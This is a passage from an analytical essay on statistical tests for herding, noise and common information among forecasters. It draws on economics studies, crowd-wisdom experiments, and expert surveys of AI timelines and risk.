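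Bernhardt and colleagues found anti-herding among US stock analysts during part of the same period, which also counts against copying as the only explanation. The two findings can both be true if analysts exaggerate small private differences while a much larger surprise affects them all.

This comparison still needs outcomes, so it cannot be used for AI forecasts about 2060. Spread alone needs no outcomes, but it can fall because people copy one another or because they have better information. Ferderer and Freedman (2016), in *Has herding undermined the collective wisdom embodied in the Blue Chip consensus?*, tried to separate these explanations by looking at how spread and accuracy change together. They used an identity:

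squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of individuals − variance of forecasts around their average

If the future becomes easier to predict, both the spread of forecasts and the error of the average forecast should fall. If forecasters become more alike without becoming individually more accurate, the spread falls but the error of the average forecast rises. In a survey of US economists, the variance of growth forecasts fell by more than 70% between 1977 and 2011. Over the same period, average forecasts made 18 to 24 months ahead became less accurate. Ferderer and Freedman attribute this to herding.

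Their definition of herding includes using similar models, which can happen without copying anyone's forecast. They note that one successful forecasting firm openly shared its computer model in the early 1990s. Moving towards the average does not by itself make the average worse. If two economists forecast 1% and 3% and both move to 2%, the average stays at 2%. If instead the economist forecasting 3% adopts the other's model and also forecasts 1%, the average falls to 1%. A shared model or an influential leader is therefore a better explanation for the decline in accuracy than a general pull towards the middle. The sample also covers only about 35 years of growth, so a few unexpected recessions could have greatly affected the result.

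### Changing the number of forecasters

*Do Financial Analysts Herd?* (2023) uses the spread of forecasts to test for herding without relying on outcomes. It builds on a model by Kim and Shim in which forecasters care about one another's forecasts. In the model, the spread falls as the group grows if forecasters want to be close to the others, and rises if they want to stand apart.

Group size could matter because the pull towards the others can be stronger in a larger group. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the square of her distance in years from the group's average, which includes her own forecast. If she has one colleague and they differ by ten years, she is five years from the average and the penalty is 25. If she instead has 19 colleagues who all give the same date, ten years from hers, she is nine and a half years from the average and the penalty is about 90.

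Large and well-known companies attract more analysts, so the number of analysts who follow a company is not random. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* therefore uses mergers between brokerage firms, which can reduce that number for reasons unrelated to the companies covered. It finds strong evidence of an incentive to herd, especially for companies that few analysts covered before the merger.

Ordinary learning could produce the same result. When more analysts publish forecasts, each has more to learn from the others, so honest forecasts may move closer together. The result also contrasts with the anti-herding that studies of forecast errors have found among stock analysts. Analysts could have both an incentive to stay close to each other's forecasts and a stronger wish for publicity, but one of the methods may instead be measuring something other than herding or anti-herding.

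### Several tests on the same currency forecasts

In their European Central Bank working paper, Allayioti and Garratt compared revision and error tests on one large dataset. The dataset's longest series runs from 1994 to 2024, and most of its nine currencies have about 40 to 50 forecasters at a time. They ran the tests separately for each forecaster who had made at least ten forecasts. The table shows the share of forecasters with each result, averaged across the nine currencies.

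| Horizon | Revision test, current consensus: herding | Revision test, lagged consensus: herding | Regression on errors: anti-herding | S above 0.5, which suggests anti-herding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 92% | 44% | 33% | 73% |
| 3 months | 88% | 47% | 53% | 81% |
| 6 months | 82% | Not available | 59% | 78% |

The first three columns count only statistically significant results, while the last counts every forecaster with S above 0.5. Few forecasters had significant results in the opposite direction, with at most about 2% anti-herding in the revision tests and at most about 2% herding in the regression on errors. The same people therefore look like herders or anti-herders depending on the test, as they would if their forecasts were noisy.

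Lagging the consensus roughly halved the share of apparent herders, but the effect varied widely across currencies. At the one-month horizon, the share fell from 92% to 23% for the Japanese yen, from 84% to 16% for the Swedish krona, and only from 98% to 80% for the New Zealand dollar.

Allayioti and Garratt's averages across forecasters do not support their claim that the apparent herding largely disappears with a lagged consensus. At the one-month horizon, the average b was between 0.76 and 0.93 with the current consensus and between 0.86 and 0.91 with the lagged one, so the average pull was just as strong. Fewer individual results were statistically significant with the lagged consensus, but many forecasters have short records, which makes it hard to detect even a large effect for one person.

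A strong pull can arise without copying. Everyone can see today's exchange rate, and a forecast far from it becomes harder to defend as the target date approaches, so forecasters who started with different views will converge even if they never look at one another's forecasts.

Allayioti and Garratt also tested whether people revise their forecasts too much. Six-month forecasts for all nine currencies tended to be too high after upward revisions and too low after downward ones. At one month, this kind of test gave a clear result for only one currency, and in the opposite direction. Overreaction to news would explain the six-month result, but so would noise, as in the other tests based on errors.

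If people copy more when they are unsure, differences in uncertainty might explain some of the apparent herding. Allayioti and Garratt added measures of market volatility, economic uncertainty and geopolitical risk to the regressions, but the overall pattern changed little.

### Telling copying, noise and common information apart

No single test can identify copying, but the main explanations predict different combinations of results. The table covers the case where forecasters had seen the earlier consensus before giving their first answer.

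| Explanation | Do forecasters move towards the earlier consensus? | S | Spread between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying that begins after an honest first answer | Yes | Below 0.5 for the revised forecasts, or 0.5 if people sincerely defer | Falls |
| Herding by the same amount each time | No, and they may move away | Below 0.5 | Changes little |
| New noise in every answer | Yes | Above 0.5 | Changes little |
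| Common information | No | 0.5 | Falls if the news settles a disagreement |

Without outcomes, researchers have only the revisions and the spread of the forecasts, but they can still use these to tell new noise from copying. Noise moves some people towards the consensus and others away from it, so the spread stays about the same, whereas it shrinks when people start copying.

But a falling spread alone does not show copying. The four researchers who corrected their hurried answers also moved closer together, and so would people who caught up with old news or stopped exaggerating. S would be above 0.5 for the first answers in all three cases, but nobody can calculate it until the outcomes are known.

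Many AI researchers may also never have seen the earlier consensus. New evidence could still move them towards it, so common information would look like copying in the revision test too. It is therefore risky to infer herding from revisions of AI timelines. One way to reduce this uncertainty is to ask some people the same question twice within a few days, without showing them anyone else's answers. If no relevant news has come out, their revisions show how large b can be from noise alone.

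## What happens when forecasters are shown one another's answers

Experimenters can separate copying from noise and shared news by randomly choosing who sees the consensus. Noise and news then affect both groups equally, so any extra convergence among those who saw the consensus comes from seeing it.

The comparison also shows how strong the influence is. In the revision test, b is the share of the gap to the consensus that people close between two answers. Let b0 be its value for people who saw nothing and b1 its value for people who saw the consensus. If seeing the consensus closes a share w of the gap that would otherwise have remained, then 1 − b1 = (1 − w)(1 − b0), which gives

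w = (b1 − b0) / (1 − b0)

The four researchers who corrected their hurried answers had a b of 0.5 without seeing anyone else's forecast. If a similar group saw the consensus and had a b of 0.7, the influence of the consensus, w, would be 0.4. The revision test alone would have given an estimate of 0.7.

Influence is much harder to detect without a comparison group. Spiro had no such group on Metaculus, where every forecaster could use ChatGPT after its release. He estimates that reliably detecting such a small effect would have taken about 500 questions.

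Forecasters can be influenced by one another's answers without herding, since it is often reasonable to learn from a consensus. An experiment can measure how far they move, but judging whether they moved too far requires comparing their forecasts with outcomes.

### Guessing Swiss statistics

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had registered in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each of six questions five times. Between rounds, they saw none of the others' answers for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and everyone's earlier answers for the remaining two. They earned money for answers close to the truth and nothing for agreeing with one another.

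In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, the spread of students' estimates fell sharply when they saw other people's answers, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. These students also became more confident than those who did not see others' answers. The researchers counted the estimates above and below the truth and took the smaller number, which is six if the truth is in the middle of a group of 12. Seeing others' answers lowered this number by about one, so a reader who relied on the range of the final answers would have been more likely to miss the truth.

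The result depends partly on which average the students saw. On the question about murders, a few students guessed far too high, so the mean of the first guesses was 838, when the true number was 198. Lorenz and colleagues measured the group's accuracy with the geometric mean, which extreme guesses affect less. For this question it was 174. But they showed students the ordinary mean, and seeing it pulled the geometric mean of their later guesses up towards the truth. They say this explains a slight fall in the group's error. On questions where most people guess too high, the same feedback could make the group less accurate.

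### Better forecasters and a worse average

In the Zurich experiment, the variance of the estimates fell and the error of their average hardly changed. By the identity that Ferderer and Freedman used, which links these two quantities to individual error, the students must have become more accurate individually. Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, write the relationship in terms of changes:

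change in individual error = change in the average's error + change in variance

Individual forecasts can therefore become more accurate even when their average gets worse, as long as their variance falls by more than the average's squared error rises. Suppose a milestone arrives in 2045. Four researchers forecast it independently, then see an older consensus forecast of 2051 and each move halfway towards it.

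| Researcher | First forecast | Revised forecast | First error (years) | Revised error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2025 | 2038 | 20 | 7 |
| Bob | 2035 | 2043 | 10 | 2 |
| Carol | 2055 | 2053 | 10 | 8 |
| Dan | 2065 | 2058 | 20 | 13 |
| Average forecast | 2045 | 2048 | 0 | 3 |

All four researchers' forecasts end up closer to the truth, but their average moves three years away from it. Their first errors cancelled out, whereas the error in the old consensus shifts every forecast in the same direction. Someone who will act on their own forecast should look at other people's, but someone who plans to average the forecasts should use the first answers.

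Pilgrim and Becker examined 2,236 trials from six earlier papers. In each trial, one group answered one question. The variance of the group's answers fell in 90% of trials. People who revised their answers were more likely to improve than get worse, even if the group's average got worse, when they either saw numerical estimates in groups where everyone had equal reach or discussed the question freely. The most accurate quarter of participants were also more likely to improve than get worse.

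Even an expert can learn from a less accurate group, provided that the expert's errors are independent of the group's. Suppose an expert's dates are typically wrong by 10 years and the group's average by 20 years. Pilgrim and Becker's formula gives the best weight for the expert's own forecast as 20² / (10² + 20²), or 80%. Giving the other 20% to the group's average reduces the expert's typical error from 10 years to about nine.

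### Hiding the consensus on Estimize

Estimize, a website where analysts, students and other users forecast company earnings, provides a test with real forecasters. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) first studied 2,147 earnings announcements between 2012 and 2015, using the site's records of who had opened the page showing other users' forecasts. Forecasts by people who had looked were about 0.7 cents more accurate than forecasts by people who had not. But Da and Huang estimate that the consensus was 3.8 cents less accurate when everyone had looked than when nobody had. That is a large difference, since the median error of the consensus was only three cents.

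Users chose whether to look at others' forecasts, and those with little private information may have looked more often. In 2015, Da and Huang therefore worked with Estimize to hide the Estimize consensus and all individual forecasts from randomly chosen users for randomly chosen companies. These users could still see the Wall Street consensus. Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with one that a user with full access had made within 24 hours of it.

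Individual forecasts were about 0.2 cents more accurate when users could see one another's forecasts, and their spread was about 11% smaller. But the average of the blind forecasts was closer to the outcome in 62 of 103 announcements. Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this difference, but a fair coin would come up heads at least 62 times in 103 tosses about 2% of the time, so the evidence that blind forecasts give a better average is good but not overwhelming.

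In a pilot covering the first 13 announcements, Da and Huang also compared users' blind forecasts with the same users' revisions after the site revealed the consensus. The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the revisions ten times, less accurate twice and equally accurate once. The differences were often tiny, as with Apple, where the errors were 7.44 and 7.45 cents. The differences in the ten cases add up to about 3.2 cents, as do those in the two cases, so the two averages were equally accurate overall.

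The experiment convinced Estimize, and in November 2015 it began having all users start without seeing one another's forecasts. For the same 1,641 companies, its consensus beat Wall Street's 57% of the time before the experiment and 64% of the time after the switch. The whole site changed at once, so something else may have contributed to the improvement. The gain was smaller for companies with more than 30 forecasts, where the consensus had already been doing better.

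In Da and Huang's error test on the 2012–2015 data, even users who had looked at the page seemed to give their own information too much weight, with a k of about −0.2, although Da and Huang call the users' behaviour herding. The negative value could be noise, but the test gives no evidence that these users moved too far towards the consensus. The average can still become less accurate because later forecasts repeat earlier evidence, as happened with the ten honest forecasters who each published the mean of all estimates so far.

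### Groups with and without a dominant member

Seeing other people's answers does not always harm the average. If everyone has equal influence, people move closer together but their average stays the same. Pilgrim and Becker show that the average moves only when influence is unequal:

shift in the average, in standard deviations = c × r

Here c measures how unequal influence is (its standard deviation divided by its mean), and r is the correlation between people's influence and their first estimates. Suppose AI timelines have a standard deviation of 20 years, c is 1, and the most influential people tend to give earlier dates, so that r is −0.3. The average then moves six years earlier without any new evidence. This shift can make the average more accurate only if the original average was too late.

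*The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports an online experiment on the effect of unequal influence, with 1,360 participants. They estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the share of a crowd wearing hats. They worked in groups of 40 and answered each question three times. In the decentralised groups, each person saw the average answer of four others. In the star-shaped groups, 39 people saw only the answer of one central person, who saw their average. People in the control groups saw no one else's answers. The table gives the error of the group's average, in standard deviations of the first answers.

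| Group | First answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Star, central person's answer in the direction of the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Star, central person's answer in the opposite direction | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The average became more accurate in 12 of the 13 decentralised groups. Individual error in these groups also fell, from 0.99 to 0.76, compared with a fall from 1.00 to 0.97 in the control groups. The average improved because less accurate participants revised their answers more than accurate participants did, even when both were equally far from the answers they saw. This gave the accurate participants slightly more influence.

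In the star-shaped groups, the result depended on where the central person's answer lay. Choosing a better central person would have been difficult, since people who were accurate on one type of question were hardly more likely to be accurate on another. Da and Huang found a similar problem on Estimize, where the most influential users were no more accurate than the rest.

Equal influence does not guarantee an improvement either. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends jointly on how concentrated influence is and how the first estimates are distributed. The results for calories and hats may therefore not carry over to AI timelines, where a few people give dates centuries away. Participants in these experiments also had little reason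 to trust one stranger more than another, whereas AI researchers know one another's reputations.

### Anonymous rounds and delayed access

The Delphi method is meant to let experts learn from one another without a few of them dominating. Experts first answer a questionnaire privately. An organiser then sends them a summary of the group's answers, sometimes with the arguments behind them, and asks them to answer again. After one or more further rounds, the organiser takes the mean or median. Anonymity makes it harder for experts to defer to a famous colleague and lets them change their minds without embarrassment. Unlike reciprocal scoring, the method does not require rewarding experts for matching one another.

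*The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014) calls the result of Lorenz and colleagues' Zurich experiment surprising because a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl found that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments made answers more accurate than no feedback. In the Zurich experiment, as in a Delphi exercise, students answered privately in several rounds and saw statistics about the group, but they could not exchange arguments. People can get new evidence from an argument, while from an average they learn only that others disagree.

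The last round of a Delphi exercise usually shows more agreement than the first, whether or not the average forecast has become more accurate. Publishing only the last round therefore makes the experts look more certain than they were when they answered alone. The first round better reflects their separate opinions, and comparing the two rounds shows how much the exercise brought their answers together.

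Websites such as Estimize separate blind forecasts from informed ones by hiding the consensus until a user has answered. They can then average the blind forecasts and still let users improve their own afterwards. But they can hide only what is on their own pages. Estimize left the Wall Street consensus visible, and someone who answers a question about AI risk may have been reading other people's estimates for years.

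### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and later saw the work of other teams. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes rewards for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, which gave participants a reason to share their best arguments.

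The experts and superforecasters still finished far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the experts' median forecasts were 20% for a global catastrophe by 2100 and 6% for human extinction, from any cause. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the final medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The institute reports that few people changed their minds.

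This is evidence against a strong general tendency to copy other people's forecasts. If the groups had started eight times apart and w had been 0.4 for both on a logarithmic scale, the experts' figure would have ended only about 1.5 times as high as the superforecasters'. However, the tournament had no comparison group that went through the same months without discussion, so we can't use it to estimate w precisely.

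The gap between the medians also does not show whether experts within each group copied one another. If three experts start at 1%, 3% and 9% and all settle on 3%, their median stays the same even though two of them have adopted the other's answer. Detecting this requires tracking the spread within each group as well as the gap between the medians.

Some participants already knew one another's views when the tournament started. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a recruitment notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked applicants about their existing views on existential risk. The forum serves a movement that has discussed AI risk for years. An expert who had adopted a well-known author's estimate in 2019 could have entered it as an individual forecast in 2022. If the expert still trusted that author more than the other participants, discussion would have changed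 the forecast little.

Earlier copying could help explain why the gap lasted. If the experts had mostly relied on one set of writers and the superforecasters on another, each group would have arrived with its own consensus and little trust in the other's. In the extreme case, the 169 forecasts would represent only two independent opinions. Participants who were most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were, so some may have thought their view was more common than it was.

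Real differences in judgment could produce the same gap. Sarma and colleagues report that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI timelines and risk. Copying among colleagues is hard to reconcile with that finding, although colleagues may follow different people outside their organisation.

The lack of movement could also be anti-herding, if participants learned something from the other side but kept their old forecasts. But those who thought the other side's arguments added nothing had no reason to change their forecasts.

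For a smaller project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people because they disagreed about the danger. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Because of this selection, the size of the gap does not show how independent AI forecasters are in general. As in the tournament, the participants' independence depends partly on whose estimates they had read and trusted before they took part.

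## What surveys and panels of AI experts reveal about independence

The main surveys of AI experts contain some evidence about whether respondents copy one another, although they weren't designed to test this. Copying should produce different patterns in the answers than reading the same news or answering in a hurry.

### How the AI Impacts surveys collect answers

The research group AI Impacts ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and released the last round in 2026. It chooses people by their publication record, which is a good starting point for independence because a survey that spreads by recommendation brings in friends who read the same things. In 2022 it wrote to a random half of the authors who had published the year before at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to every author they could reach who had published in 2022 at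 any of six venues. They found email addresses for 20,066 of about 21,800 authors. Of those with working addresses, 15% replied, and most could claim a $50 reward.

Grace and colleagues sent each author they surveyed a private link, promised that the results would be anonymous, and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. They assigned question wordings at random. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached, and the other half gave the chance of reaching it within set numbers of years. Some answered about machines that can do every task, others about machines that can do every occupation. Each person answered about only four of 39 narrower tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates.

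Because replies are private, respondents can't copy each other while the survey is open. No information cascade can start, and nobody can defer to a famous colleague's answer. But what respondents have already read can still influence them. Grace included links to earlier rounds in the invitation, so respondents could look up the old forecast just before giving a new one. Two widely signed open letters about AI had also appeared that year.

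Many respondents probably had little private information. Only 10.3% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest. Among those who had given the subject little or no thought, the median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster from AI was 5%, the same as in the whole sample. Grace reasonably takes this as evidence that the 5% did not result from worried researchers volunteering more often. How people who had barely considered the question arrived at 5% is less clear. They may have picked up a figure in circulation, which would be deference, or 5% may be what people write when they mean a small chance worth taking seriously.

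### Spread, wording and round numbers

Herding and deference to a single source both pull answers together, so a wide spread is evidence against them. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the range of raw answers from the 2023 survey. The middle 70% of answers lie between the two outer columns of the table.

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
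|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance that machines can do all tasks | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance that machines can do all occupations | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of all tasks within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance of all occupations within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |

These answers put an upper limit on how far some respondents can have herded towards the previous survey. In 2022 AI Impacts reported a 50% chance by 2059, which was 36 years away in 2023. If someone shifts their honest date a share k of the way towards 2059, the date they report must be at least 36k years away, even if their honest date is tomorrow. The 15% who answered seven years or less therefore had a k of at most 7/36, or about 0.19. This limit applies only to herding towards the 2022 survey, so someone who answered seven years could still have copied that figure from a bolder forecaster.

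Noise, anti-herding and pooling answers to differently worded questions also widen the spread. Respondents asked for chances and those asked for years differed by 17 years. If two equally sized groups differ by that much and each has a standard deviation of 20 years, the pooled standard deviation is 21.7 years. The gap between tasks and occupations matters far more. The aggregate forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, although the two questions describe nearly the same event. Pooling two groups that are 69 years apart would double the standard deviation to about 40 years, even if both groups had the same evidence.

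These gaps can help reveal copying because respondents were randomly assigned a wording. The two groups had, on average, the same evidence and had read the same forecasters. A respondent who had copied someone else's date should give roughly that date under either wording. If half of the respondents had done so, the other half's answers would have had to differ by about 34 years between wordings to produce an average gap of 17. More likely, most people worked out an answer on the spot. Neither herding nor common information predicts such gaps, since both should affect the two groups equally. However, the gaps do not show that respondents were independent, because shared wording is also a source of common error.

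Experts may be more likely to copy others' answers to the task question than to the occupation question. Of 20 articles Adamczewski examined that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a forecast for tasks or occupations, and six of those gave only the task forecast. A researcher who defers to the survey is therefore much more likely to have seen the task forecast of 2047 than the occupation forecast of 2116. Answers about tasks are also somewhat closer together, with the 85th percentile seven times the 15th, compared with ten times for occupations. But the citations came after the survey, so they could not have influenced its answers, and the wider spread for occupations may exist because people find a more distant date harder to judge.

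Respondents often gave round numbers. When they were asked for years at set chances, Adamczewski's 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles for tasks and occupations make up 18 figures, of which 16 are multiples of five. About four would be if people had used all whole numbers equally. This is noise from rounding, since shared information would not lead people to favour 20 years over 19. Exact copying of the 2022 survey would produce a cluster at 36 years, but people who copied and rounded would write 35 or 40 and be indistinguishable from others who gave round numbers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) links to the anonymised answers, so anyone can count how many people gave exactly 36.

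Bunching also makes medians look more stable than opinions are. Suppose 40 of 100 people put the chance of disaster below 5%, 20 put it at exactly 5% and 40 put it higher. Nine people could move from the highest group to the lowest without changing the median. Similarly, between 2022 and 2023 the mean probability that respondents gave to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%. An unchanged median is therefore weak evidence that people were holding on to the last published figure.

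### A shift of 13 years

In surveys by Grace and colleagues, the aggregate date for machines that can do every task moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060 (first reported as 2059, before small corrections). In 2023 it was 2047. Sampling noise cannot plausibly explain a shift that large. Even if individual dates had a standard deviation of 50 years, the difference between the averages of 461 people in 2022 and 1,714 people in 2023 would have a standard error of only 2.6 years. The 2023 survey also covered six venues instead of two, but people from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

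Herding towards the published consensus would have kept the 2023 average closer to 2059. If everyone in 2023 had moved halfway from their own estimate to 2059, those estimates would have had to average 2035 to produce the reported 2047. So either there was little herding of this kind, or respondents' real opinions changed even more than their reported forecasts did.

Common information is the most natural explanation. In the 14 months between the surveys, researchers saw the launch of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first versions of Claude, but they also saw one another's reactions. A researcher who brought a date forward because of GPT-4 would look the same in the data as one who did so because respected colleagues had become alarmed. The surveys cannot show who revised towards whom, because the published answers are anonymous and are not linked by respondent across rounds.

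Forecasts for the narrower milestones moved less uniformly. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier. If respondents had only absorbed a general mood that everything was speeding up, more of the tasks should have moved in the same direction. But each task received fewer answers, so some of the variation may be noise, and many of the tasks were already expected too soon for their dates to move 13 years earlier.

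The forecast for one of the hardest milestones later moved the other way. In 2023 the aggregate forecast gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports a median of about 2054 from the December 2024 round, which had over 1,000 respondents. The two figures summarise the answers differently, so the four-year delay may not reflect a real change in opinion. It is still hard to reconcile with the idea that every respondent follows the latest news.

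### LEAP and the same people asked again

Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, LEAP can follow individuals over time. Its panel also includes policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the panel every month and asks members of the public the same questions for comparison.

The panel's experts disagree widely too. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 LEAP question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The experts' answers had a lower quartile of 30% and an upper quartile of 81%. This 51-point gap shows that the experts did not all adopt the same forecast, but they could have split into two camps that each adopted a different one.

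In the eighth wave, in spring 2026, the institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

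LEAP's dates are not directly comparable with the AI Impacts survey's 2047, because they leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Including it gives experts a 40% chance by 2050 (80% times 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (80% times 75%), so the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. LEAP's definition also excludes physical work, which should make its date earlier than one for all tasks. Once the questions are made comparable, the three sources agree less than they appear to, so the similarity of their dates is weak evidence of either copying or independent confirmation.

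In the eighth wave, the institute also repeated a question from the first wave (summer 2025) for the first time. The question uses the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards are a level 7 technology, electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and the rise of humans is level 10. Panelists estimated the chance that AI would reach each level by 2040. The table shows the average expected level among people who answered both times.

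| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17. Copying could have contributed, since the institute published the first wave's results in November 2025. But superforecasters ended slightly above the experts' earlier average, so moving towards that average cannot account for the whole change. The experts also moved further from the superforecasters' earlier position. News that raised everyone's estimates, and raised low estimates more, explains both movements.

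Experts also agreed more on which level was most likely, with the share choosing level 8 rising from 38% to 53%. Level 8, a "technology of the century", was the headline answer from the first wave. Deference to that answer would produce this increase, but so would a general rise in estimates that moved experts from level 7 to level 8.

The individual changes point to a good deal of noise. About 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by more than one. If participants had responded to the same news in the same way, their forecasts would have moved mostly in one direction. Some may have read the news differently, and others may have rushed their forecasts, as Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, says he did.

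LEAP's data would allow several of the tests that economists use. An analyst could run the revision test with the first wave's average as the consensus, but nobody had seen that average when they first answered, so honest learning could look like copying. Using a lagged consensus for this question would require the institute to ask it a third time. The analyst could then check whether people moved from their 2026 answers towards the 2025 average, which they could read before the 2026 survey.

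The institute could already compare the spread of the same people's answers in 2025 and 2026. It could also check whether economists moved towards other economists and computer scientists towards other computer scientists. If it recorded when people submitted their answers, it could compare forecasts of METR's benchmark from before and after May 8, when METR added the result for Mythos. That would measure the effect of one piece of common information within a single wave, although only answers from the last few days could reflect the new result. LEAP's scenario question would be a poor choice for any of these tests because it asks how the panel will vote.

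No one appears to have published a test for herding in LEAP forecast revisions yet. The institute's account of the eighth wave gives the average changes and the share of participants who revised their forecasts, but not whether those far from the consensus moved towards it.

### Copying a consensus that people misjudge

To herd deliberately, forecasters need some idea of what others think. Grace and colleagues asked 671 researchers how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when human-level machines would arrive, and 44% answered "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Most respondents evidently had some idea of the typical view, but their own dates were so widely spread that many of them must have been wrong about it.

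In a smaller survey, *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The participants included 18 experts in AI research and policy, along with philosophers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds. The median participant gave a 50% chance that someone would create a digital mind by 2050. The survey also asked participants to predict their peers' forecasts about timing. AI experts underestimated their own group's median, guessing 32% when it was 50%.

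Because the AI experts misperceived the group's consensus, they cannot have deliberately and successfully matched one another. One could argue more broadly that they were not herding.

But experts can herd towards a consensus they have misjudged. Suppose an expert believes the chance is 40%, thinks the others say 32%, and moves halfway, reporting 36%. If the group's actual median is 50%, she has moved away from it, and a test based on that median would classify her as an anti-herder. If everyone in the group moved a quarter of the way towards 32% and the reported median was still 50%, the median of their honest beliefs must have been 56%. A misperceived consensus can therefore distort the result as much as a real one, and someone who looked only at the answers would not suspect the direction.

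The size of the mistake is uncertain. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the median of 18 people has a standard error of about nine points. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample probably includes too many people who think digital minds are likely or important, so a guess of 32% may be closer to the truth about AI experts in general. Experts do not always misjudge others in the same direction. The most worried participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament overestimated how worried others were.

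The more serious reply is that people may copy a smaller circle. A researcher may know what her supervisor and favourite writers think without knowing what hundreds of strangers think. Suppose six of 12 experts follow a writer who says 70%, and the other six follow one who says 30%. Each repeats that writer's figure and assumes everyone else agrees. Their answers are far apart, and nobody guesses the group's true average of 50%, yet the 12 answers contain the evidence of only two people. Experts can therefore disagree widely and misjudge the consensus even when all of them are copying.

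This is a particular concern for the digital minds survey, because Caviola and Saad recruited partly through research groups and professional contacts. The AI Impacts surveys draw on a much wider population, but they also show a sign of clustering. Respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia expected human-level machines 11 years earlier than everyone else. If dates have a standard deviation of 20 years, an 11-year gap between two groups accounts for at most about 8% of the variance. Region of study is therefore not the grouping that matters most, if any does. Differences in culture or local news could also explain the gap without respondents copying one another. To find the social circles that matter more, a survey would have to ask respondents whom they read and talk to.

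Very different groups may agree without having separate evidence. Caviola and Saad cite a larger survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which AI researchers and the US public both gave a median date of 2050 for a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience. The public is unlikely to have reached that year through its own research on machine consciousness, so the appeal of a round date explains the match better than independent investigation does.

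### What experts disagree about

A forecast can combine several beliefs, and people may copy one of them while forming the others on their own. The 2026 study of AI's economic effects by Karger and colleagues separated experts' disagreement about future growth into disagreement about how fast AI would advance and disagreement about how the same progress would affect the economy. Most of it came from beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI.

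To illustrate such a decomposition, suppose four economists agree that growth will be 2% a year without rapid AI progress. They differ on how likely rapid progress is and on what growth it would bring.

| Economist | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 3% | 2.1% |
| Bob | 20% | 3% | 2.2% |
| Carol | 10% | 9% | 2.7% |
| Dan | 20% | 9% | 3.4% |

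Most of the disagreement among the four forecasters comes from their views on how much economic growth rapid AI progress would bring. If all four used the average chance of rapid progress, 15%, their forecasts would still have 76% of the original variance. If they instead agreed that rapid progress would bring 6% growth but kept their own views of its likelihood, only 15% of the variance would remain. The other 9% comes from the interaction between the two beliefs.

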